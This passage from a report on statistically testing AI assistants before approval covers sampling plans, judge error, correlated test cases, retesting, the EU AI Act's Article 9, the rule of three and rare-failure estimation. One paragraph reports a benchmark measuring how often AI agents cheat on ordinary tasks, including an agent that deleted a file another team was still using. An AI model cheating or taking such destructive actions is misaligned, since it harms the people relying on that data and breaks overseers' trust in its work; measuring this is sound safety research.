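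Requiring success on all k tries rewards consistency. If a request has a 2% chance of a bad answer each time, the chance of eight good answers in a row is 0.98⁸, or 85%. The two assistants described earlier each fail on 1 request in 2,500, one through occasional mistakes on flood questions and the other by always failing on a few particular requests. With eight tries per request, about 0.3% of requests would produce at least one failure from the first assistant, but only 0.04% would from the second. The criterion makes the first assistant look worse, even though customers who ask once would see as many failures from one as from the other.

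Testing each prompt repeatedly is still useful because it uncovers faults that don't show up in a single answer. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 categories. The conventional test used three answers to each prompt at temperature 0, while a deeper test used repeated answers at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the conventional test had substantially different failure rates on the deeper one.

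A limit on expected loss comes closest to what the insurer cares about. The common error costs an average of $0.20 per request and the rare one $5, for a total of $5.20. If the insurer will accept at most $1 per request, it should refuse approval. But a test of 5,000 requests is too small to estimate this loss reliably. It would probably contain no rare error, so the estimate would be around $0.20 and the system would pass. If one did appear, the estimate would jump to about $200.

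Expected loss is also the same for five losses of $1 million as for 250,000 losses of $20. A company that could absorb the small losses but not the large ones might instead limit tail loss, for example the average loss on the 1% of requests with the largest losses. That average is about $520 for the insurer's assistant, and it would be $20 if the same $5 million came entirely from small errors. Estimating it also requires a sample that includes rare errors.

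Both measures need a numerical weight for every error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a developer can weight one type of error more heavily than another in the score, but that doing so assumes the two harms are comparable. This assumption is harmless for an insurer comparing the cost of phone calls with the cost of payouts, but much more controversial when one of the harms is a patient's death.

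The insurer could combine three criteria by capping the overall failure rate, setting a tighter limit for questions about cover, and refusing approval after any confirmed false statement about cover. Each criterion would have a clear purpose, but none would make the rare error likely to appear in the test.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Every one of these criteria depends on a judge, whose errors can be larger than the failure rate it is supposed to measure. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will flag a share q of all outputs:

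q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a system actually fails 0.1% of the time, the judge will flag about 1.1% of replies (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999). Among 10,000 replies, 10 would be real failures, and the judge would flag 9 of them along with about 100 acceptable replies.

On the 500-reply plan, this system would pass almost every time with a perfect judge, but only about 54% of the time with this one. A judge that misses failures causes the opposite error. If it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real failures, a system with a 2% failure rate would appear to have a 1% rate, and its chance of approval would rise from 7% to 62%.

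Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, which is 0.1%, the true rate.

The correction is accurate only if the insurer knows the judge's specificity precisely. If the insurer believed the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, its corrected estimate would double to 0.2%, and if it believed 98.9%, the estimate would fall below zero. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 acceptable replies, far more than most teams would label to check a judge.

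When failures are rare, it usually takes less work to have people review everything the judge flags. In the example, they would read 109 of the 10,000 replies and find 9 real failures after discarding the false alarms. Dividing 9 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the actual total of 10. The insurer still needs to know the sensitivity, and it may have no real cases of the rare error to measure it on. Employees could write false confirmations of flood cover and see how many the judge catches, but these may be easier to spot than the ones a model produces.

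Reviewing only flagged replies could also reduce the 50,000 hours needed to check a million replies for the rare error. A judge built to detect false confirmations, with 99% specificity, would flag about 10,000 acceptable replies in that million, and people could review those in roughly 500 hours. If the judge's sensitivity really was 90%, they would find 4 or 5 of the 5 real errors.

### When test cases are related

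The binomial formula also assumes that replies are independent. Tests of language models often break this assumption by asking the same question several times, or by building many cases from one template or document. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, for example because of conditions on the supplier's servers, and that ignoring this can make the results look more certain than they are.

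Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of replies, m is the number of replies in each group of related cases, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. At ρ = 0, the replies are independent, so each counts as a separate case. At ρ = 1, all the replies in a group succeed or fail together, so the group counts as one case.

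Suppose the insurer saves effort by choosing 100 requests and taking five replies to each, for 500 replies in all, and applies the usual limit of five failures. If each request either always fails or never does, one bad request produces five failures, so the system passes if at most one of the 100 requests is bad. A system with a 2% failure rate would pass 40% of the time, compared with 7% if the insurer tested 500 separate requests. In both cases, a passing report would show 500 replies and no more than five failures.

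The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a recent safety ranking from the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how hard it can be to tell how much evidence is behind a percentage. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

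If every scenario had a single variant, a model would make 125 runs. The effective sample size for a claim about ordinary tasks in general would then be between 25 and 125, depending on how consistently the model behaves within a scenario. It could fall below 25 if scenarios in the same environment resemble each other. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. The 95% confidence interval around that score would be about 4% to 14% with 125 independent runs, and about 2% to 25% with an effective sample of 25.

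OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, a gap wide enough to be convincing even with 25 cases. Applying an acceptance criterion takes more evidence than ranking models. A buyer who required a cheating rate below 5% could not tell whether Gemini 4 Neon met the requirement from its score of 8.0% on an effective sample of 25. Astra's score could also depend on a single scenario, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score exactly 0.8%. Replacing that scenario could change the score to zero.

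Whether the number of scenarios limits the evidence depends on what the score is meant to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this in February 2026. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between repeated answers. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to generalized accuracy, which makes its interval wider. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

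Approval nearly always concerns how a system will handle future requests. An insurer, for example, needs to know how its assistant will handle the next million requests, and the results on 500 old ones matter only as a guide to those. Repeating each request makes the estimate for that request more precise, but beyond a certain point it is better to spend the money on testing new requests.

That point depends on the task. The agency's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. The agency applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models were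 more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated a fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. Repeating a table question would therefore add less information than repeating a fallacy question. The method generally gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge.

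### Testing until the system passes

A sampling plan's error rates apply to one test. If the insurer keeps testing with fresh samples until the system passes, a bad system gets several chances to be lucky. Under the 500-reply plan, a system that fails 2% of the time passes with probability 0.065, so its chance of passing at least once in five tries is

1 − (1 − 0.065)⁵ ≈ 0.29

A plan that would approve the bad system 7% of the time now approves it nearly 30% of the time, even though each of the five tests was sound. If the team files only the last result, nobody reading the file can detect the problem.

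A team can do this without intending to. It may blame the first failure on a strange batch of requests, the second on a slow server and the third on a strict judge, and each explanation may be reasonable. The same thing happens when a team tries 20 prompts and submits the one with the best score, or decides after the test which of several criteria should count. With a language model, rerunning the same requests is enough to cause this, because the answers vary.

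Retesting is harmless if the plan allows for it from the start. Dodge and Romig designed plans in which a borderline first sample leads to a second. The insurer could permit five tries but lower the limit from five failures to three. The 2% system would then have less than a 5% chance of passing any of the five tries, while a system with a failure rate of 0.5% would almost certainly pass at least one. The insurer could instead pool the results and allow at most 25 failures in 2,500 replies. The 2% system would then have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. Either approach requires a record of every test, including the failed ones.

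Retesting is justified after a repair because the system has changed, but the new test needs new requests. If the developers look up the ten requests that failed and add an instruction for each to the prompt, the assistant may answer all 500 correctly the second time and still fail on 2% of other requests. The insurer should keep some requests hidden from the developers, and replace them once someone has used the results to change the system.

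### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which covers risk management, will require developers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment and credit scoring, to set an acceptance criterion in advance. Paragraph 8, in the European Commission's *Article 9* text, requires them to test such a system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. Under paragraph 5, the risk that remains after all precautions must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

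The article doesn't define a probabilistic threshold or give a value for one, and it doesn't specify a sample size, a confidence level or a way to check the judge. A rule requiring 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 2% would seem to qualify, but a much weaker rule might too. The thresholds must be set before the test, so a developer cannot lower them after seeing a disappointing score. But the paragraph allows testing at any time during development and doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a developer could keep testing against the same threshold until the system passes.

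The provider sets the numerical criteria. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It usually also assesses its own compliance, although some systems need an outside assessment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that explains what level of accuracy is appropriate under the Act. They doubt that future standards will settle the matter, because acceptable error rates depend on the use and on value judgements that standards bodies tend to avoid.

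The draft European standard for Article 9, released for comment in May, supports their view. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Leaving those levels to providers is defensible, because no single failure rate could suit both a medical scanner and a recruitment tool. But it also lets a company with a commercial interest in approval choose the standard it has to meet. A regulator can challenge that choice only if the provider has documented its reasons.

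None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Article 9 without changing it. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that these dates will apply whether or not the technical standards are ready.

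Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 9's requirements for some products where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection.

Article 9 would probably not apply to the insurer's assistant. The Act's list covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance, not those that answer questions about a warehouse's flood cover. The article also addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC states that its draft is not meant for managing the risks that organisations themselves face. A million-dollar payout is such a risk, so the insurer has to set its own limit.

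## What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the insurer will refuse approval if it finds even one false confirmation of cover in testing. It draws 10,000 requests at random from the kind it expects to receive, and a judge that never misses such an error reads the replies. The assistant makes the $20 error about 100 times but never makes the million-dollar error of confirming cover that a customer lacks. The true rate of the million-dollar error may still be above zero, and the insurer needs to know how high it could be.

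### The rule of three

If the assistant makes the error with probability p and the replies are independent, the chance of n replies without the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

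p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

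| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 1 million requests | Chance that an assistant with the insurer's rare error gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 95% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | under 0.0001% |

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the insurer still cannot rule out 300 false confirmations a year, which would cost $300 million. The true figure in the example is five a year. The upper bound is 60 times as high because 10,000 tests are too few to reliably distinguish five false confirmations a year from none.

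The insurer would need 3 million clean tests, or three years' worth of requests, to show that the assistant makes the error at most once in a million requests. The assistant would also have to be much better than that limit to be likely to pass. If it made the error once in a million requests on average, it would get through all 3 million tests cleanly only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it could make the error only about once in 28 million requests.

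The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of succeeding on every test. This doesn't mean that a particular system that passes has a 95% probability of being better than the bound. If 980 of 1,000 candidate systems fail at exactly the rate the test should exclude and the other 20 never fail, about 49 of the bad systems will pass along with the 20 good ones, so most of the systems that pass will be bad.

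Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. For the largest benchmark in Kaur's review, with 2,100 items, the bound is 0.14%. Kaur argues that such benchmarks still have value, because 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to exclude a harm rate of 1%. They are weak evidence only about rarer harms.

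Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result should favour the lower of two possible harm rates when one is half the other. With 520 clean prompts, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about 14-fold when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3-fold when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. For the insurer, the comparable rates are 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 400,000, and 10,000 clean tests would raise the odds of the lower rate by 2.5%. A single false confirmation among the 10,000 would nearly double the odds of the higher rate.

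These calculations require the number of tests, which developers do not always publish. A reported failure rate of 0% could also hide failures, since 4 in 1,000 rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several AI developers and found that the counts measured different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula.

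Applying this mathematics to software requires more than a correct count. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions, including that the requests follow the same distribution as in real use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the tester detects every failure. If the insurer's judge caught only half of the false confirmations, the bound would double to 6/n.

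The software must also start each test without memory of the last one. An assistant that remembers earlier messages breaks this condition within a conversation. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by treating everything between one reset and the next as a single input. The insurer would then count conversations rather than replies. If its 10,000 clean replies came from 2,000 conversations, the bound would be 0.15% per conversation.

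### Why an average hides the cost

The rare error costs the insurer $5 million a year, against $200,000 for the common one, although only one failure in 2,001 is of the rare kind. The chance that a test of 10,000 requests contains even one rare error is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The overall failure rate is almost useless as a guide to this loss. Eliminating the rare error would lower the failure rate only from 1.0005% to 1%, but it would save the insurer $5 million a year. Halving the common error would cut the failure rate by about half but save only $100,000.

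Estimating the average cost per request does not solve the problem, because the estimate depends on whether a rare error occurs during the test. If 100 insurers each tested an identical assistant on 10,000 requests, about 95 would estimate the annual cost at around $200,000 and nearly all the others at about $100 million, when the true figure is $5.2 million. The estimates are correct on average, but that is little help to an insurer that runs only one test.

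The usual margin of error doesn't show this, because it depends on how much the costs vary within the sample. For a sample with 100 errors of $20 and no rare error, the standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about $160,000 to $240,000 a year. The true cost is more than 20 times the top of that interval. The insurer would need more than 18 million requests to reduce the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) to a tenth of the true average.

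The example is also simpler than real life because every rare error in it costs the same. Insurance losses are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large ones make up much of the total. Suppose that for every ten false confirmations costing $1 million there is one costing $10 million, and for every ten of those there is one costing $100 million. Each size of loss then adds $5 million to the average year, for a total of $15 million. But 58% of years would contain no loss above $1 million, so even a full year of real use would probably make the problem look much smaller than it is. If the pattern continued without limit, the expected loss would be infinite, and the average loss in a sample would tend to rise with the sample's size.

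A clean test therefore puts an upper bound only on how often errors occur. To bound expected loss, the insurer must also know the most that one error can cost, which it can lower by capping payouts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, likewise finds that a clean test bounds an agent's risk only when combined with a model of the losses from failures.

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

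Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software whose failure could kill people. Such software typically had to have a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours.

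If the software had a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Copies running at once | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

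One failure is far too few to estimate a rate precisely, and Butler and Finelli note that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. A test with no failures would have to run even longer. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that a system reaches a given average time between failures, testers must run it for three times that long without a failure.

Reliability growth models are meant to shorten testing by using the history of repairs. Programmers run the software until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. The model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolates it to the latest version. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth.

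A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs to meet the target. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the data, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a system that receives one input a minute and that testers can run at 1,000 times normal speed, the wait still ranged from 19 to 66 years.

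Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that testing and repair improve reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them achieves less. In one command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. Data from large IBM systems showed that about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use.

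Littlewood's more serious objection for safety-critical systems is that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault. The curve extrapolates from earlier repairs, so it cannot rule this out. The objection applies strongly to the insurer's assistant, because a new instruction in the prompt becomes part of the input for every answer. A change that stops one false confirmation could therefore cause another.

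Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the clean tests since the last repair, but even that can be too lenient. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a stricter rule from earlier work, under which the assessor still counts the failure and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In their example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. This requires 4,602 demands if the software has never failed, and 9,229 in total if it has failed once.

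Another way to try to avoid long tests is to use redundant versions of a program. Separate teams write three versions, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about 3 times in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's modest failure rate and use it to calculate the system's much lower rate.

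The calculation depends entirely on the versions failing independently. For a system that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour under that assumption. Without it, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and Littlewood adds that even versions written with no contact between the teams will tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

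Testers cannot tell whether two versions fail independently by looking for joint failures, because joint failures are too rare to observe. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, even though that rate could be hundreds of times higher than independence implies.

The insurer would face the same difficulty if it added a second model to check the first. Suppose each model wrongly confirms flood cover once in 200,000 requests. Both would be wrong once in 40 billion requests if their errors were independent, but if the same confusingly worded policies caused the errors in both, they could be wrong together as often as either is alone. The second model may well be worth having, but the insurer cannot multiply the two rates without evidence that the errors are independent.

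### How far the argument applies to language models

The insurer's target of one error in a million requests is far less demanding than an aircraft manufacturer's. The insurer can also run many requests at once instead of waiting for them to arrive. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can establish very low failure rates for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test.

Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a million inputs takes about 4.6 million tests with no failures. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in which Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine would run 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes. Most of the time went on the test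 oracle, the program that decides whether each answer is correct. The oracle could do this because it had a formal specification to check against.

No such specification exists for a conversation about insurance. Experts would need 150,000 hours to check 3 million replies, and a model judge, though faster, might miss false confirmations. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini observed that cheaper computing had made very long tests of ordinary software feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had become more important. For the insurer, too, the judge is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the number of requests.

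A system can be reliable even if nobody can test it this thoroughly. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it enters service, and notes that the safety records of recent civil aircraft had borne out the claims made for them. The insurer's assistant might also be much safer than its test can show, but the insurer has to decide before it has a safety record like the aircraft's.

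### An even chance of another clean run

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but an insurer may want to know how likely the next year is to pass without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an assessor begins with almost no opinion about the failure rate, a period without failure gives only about an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length.

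The argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and revises these probabilities in the light of the test. One way to represent near-ignorance is to treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability of each value becomes proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, because a system with a high failure rate would seldom have produced that result. The chance that the next m requests will also be clean is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over these revised probabilities:

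∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the chance is just over one half. After 10,000 clean tests, the insurer would have a 99% chance of getting through the next 100 requests without a false confirmation, a 91% chance for the next 1,000, a 50% chance for the next 10,000, and a 1% chance for a full year of 1 million. To be 90% sure of a clean year, the insurer would need about 9 million clean tests.

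The exact figure depends on the prior. If every failure rate is treated as equally likely, there is an even chance, before any test, that the assistant gets at least half of its answers wrong, which nobody would believe of a system up for approval. Another standard prior for representing ignorance puts more weight on very low failure rates and gives a 71% chance of a second clean run. Under either prior, 10,000 clean tests are weak evidence about the next million requests.

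The formula is also a reason to start small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that when regulators certify a new type of aircraft, they need confidence only in, say, the first six months of its working life, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the experience supports confidence in a longer period and a larger fleet. The insurer could similarly release its assistant to a few customers and expand later, provided that employees check the early replies about cover instead of waiting for a flood to expose a mistake.

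### Using evidence from before the test

Most assessors know something about a system before they test it. They may know how the developers designed the software, which analyses it has passed and how similar systems have performed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles to establish very low accident rates, but argue that prior knowledge can help substantially if a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety.

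Such knowledge is difficult to put into numbers without exaggerating it. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor specifies only part of a prior. For example, the assessor might specify only 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain level. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

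Suppose the insurer wants to be 95% confident that its assistant makes the rare error no more than once in a million requests. Before the test, it has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million. In the least favourable prior, all of θ sits at exactly 1 in 10 million, and the rest sits just above 1 in a million, where an unacceptable assistant is most likely to survive the test. After n clean tests, the insurer's confidence is

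θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where ε is 1 in 10 million and b is 1 in a million. Setting this equal to 95% gives the number of clean tests the insurer needs.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean tests needed | Chance that an assistant with a rate of 1 in 200,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | under 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 0.02% |
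| 90% | 830,000 | 1.6% |
| 94% | 214,000 | 34% |

Strong prior evidence can therefore remove the need for most of the testing, but an insurer that starts from an even chance needs no fewer tests than the rule of three requires. The last column shows the danger of overconfidence. If the insurer were wrongly 94% confident in the assistant before testing, the assistant in the example would have about a one in three chance of passing. An insurer that started at 95% confidence would not need to test at all.

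The method can also use a belief that the software has no faults, and Salako and Muhammad give a general formula for this case. If an assessor believes before testing that the software has an even chance of being fault-free, the formula implies at least an 83% chance that one clean run will be followed by another of equal length, up from about 50% under near-ignorance. Such a belief can be reasonable for a small program that looks up whether a policy covers floods. It is much harder to defend for a language model, because the softmax gives every token some probability, so a wrong answer is nearly always possible unless the decoder excludes unlikely tokens.

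Prior evidence needs its own justification, and treating it cautiously can greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad started with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, under which 4,602 failure-free demands were enough to support each of three reliability claims. They then kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, which raised the requirement to between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands. Much of the original prior's contribution came from its exact shape, which an assessor would rarely have evidence for. They warn that partial priors also strongly influence the result when the target reliability is extremely high.

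More old evidence doesn't remove this dependence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves to new operating conditions. In its worked example, the assessor begins with 80% confidence, which rises to 84.4% after 200 scenarios without failure under the new conditions. Adding another 1,000 scenarios without failure from the old conditions raises it to 89.9%. As more old scenarios are added, confidence levels off at a limit that depends on both the prior assumptions and the old record.

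Evidence from an earlier version of the software is even harder to use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that high prior confidence could reduce the amount of testing to a feasible level, but requires the tests to be run on the same version of the software that the reliability claim covers. An insurer whose supplier updates the model every few months may never accumulate enough tests on one version.

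The original requirement for the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts reviewing the system's software had evidence from its development, from extensive testing and from an automated analysis of the code. According to Littlewood, they agreed that this evidence justified a claim of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000. A re-examination of the plant's wider safety case found that the weaker figure was enough. Establishing the original figure with 99% confidence by testing alone takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that kind after the plant had its licence.

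Assessors of language models have less to draw on. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence in a system other than testing it in operation. An insurer can read the supplier's test results, but those are also samples of outputs, usually from other uses. It would need 23 million tests without a failure to establish with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million, as in the table. An insurer that hopes to avoid 2 million tests in this way therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as reliable knowledge of how the assistant decides whether a policy covers a flood.

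## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 10,000 requests that finds no failures cannot rule out a failure rate 60 times the true one, and checking millions of replies would cost the insurer too much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that people use language models so heavily that events developers almost never see in testing will still occur after release. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a test of affordable size. One is to test mostly where failures are likely, then correct the result for the uneven sampling. Another is to measure how close each request comes to failing, then extrapolate to a larger number of requests. Which method helps depends on why the failure is rare.

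### Rare answers and rare inputs

The insurer's rate of one false confirmation in 200,000 requests could arise in two ways. If 2% of requests concern flood cover, the assistant might have a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting each of them wrong. Or it might always misread one obsolete clause that comes up in 1 of 200,000 requests. As with the two assistants described earlier, asking the same question repeatedly is a good way to find occasional wrong answers to common questions, but not to find a rare input that the assistant always gets wrong.

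*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rare answers appear when a tester repeats the same query. The researchers sent 313 harmful queries to five fairly small models with published weights. The queries were direct requests that made no attempt to get round the models' safeguards. For each query, the researchers took one answer built from the most likely tokens and then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1.0. An automated judge scored every answer.

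| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On single answers, Llama-3.1-8B looked exactly as safe as Qwen2.5-7B. After 10,000 answers the two were ten percentage points apart.

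The 74% is the share of queries that drew at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 tries, so it can be high even when harmful answers are rare. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one in 10,000 tries. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of queries even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, because a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce that entire figure. Unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's answers, most of the queries in the 74% did draw a harmful answer.

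Newer, stronger models are also inconsistent, though less so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when success required 16 correct answers, four to each of four closely related prompts. These percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

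The exam helps separate the two kinds of rarity. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of its answers right. If its errors had been random, it would have had a 70% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row, but its actual rate was 92.4%. Most of its errors came from a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

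Success on one prompt did not reliably predict success on the others in its group. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four prompts, it usually erred on only one of them. In a group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the prompt. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that version and 11 in total on the other three. An insurer that tests one wording of a flood question could easily miss a fault that another wording triggers.

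Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found a similar concentration in school arithmetic. They took nine word problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. In the cases they highlight, a single value in one blank accounted for most of a model's failures:

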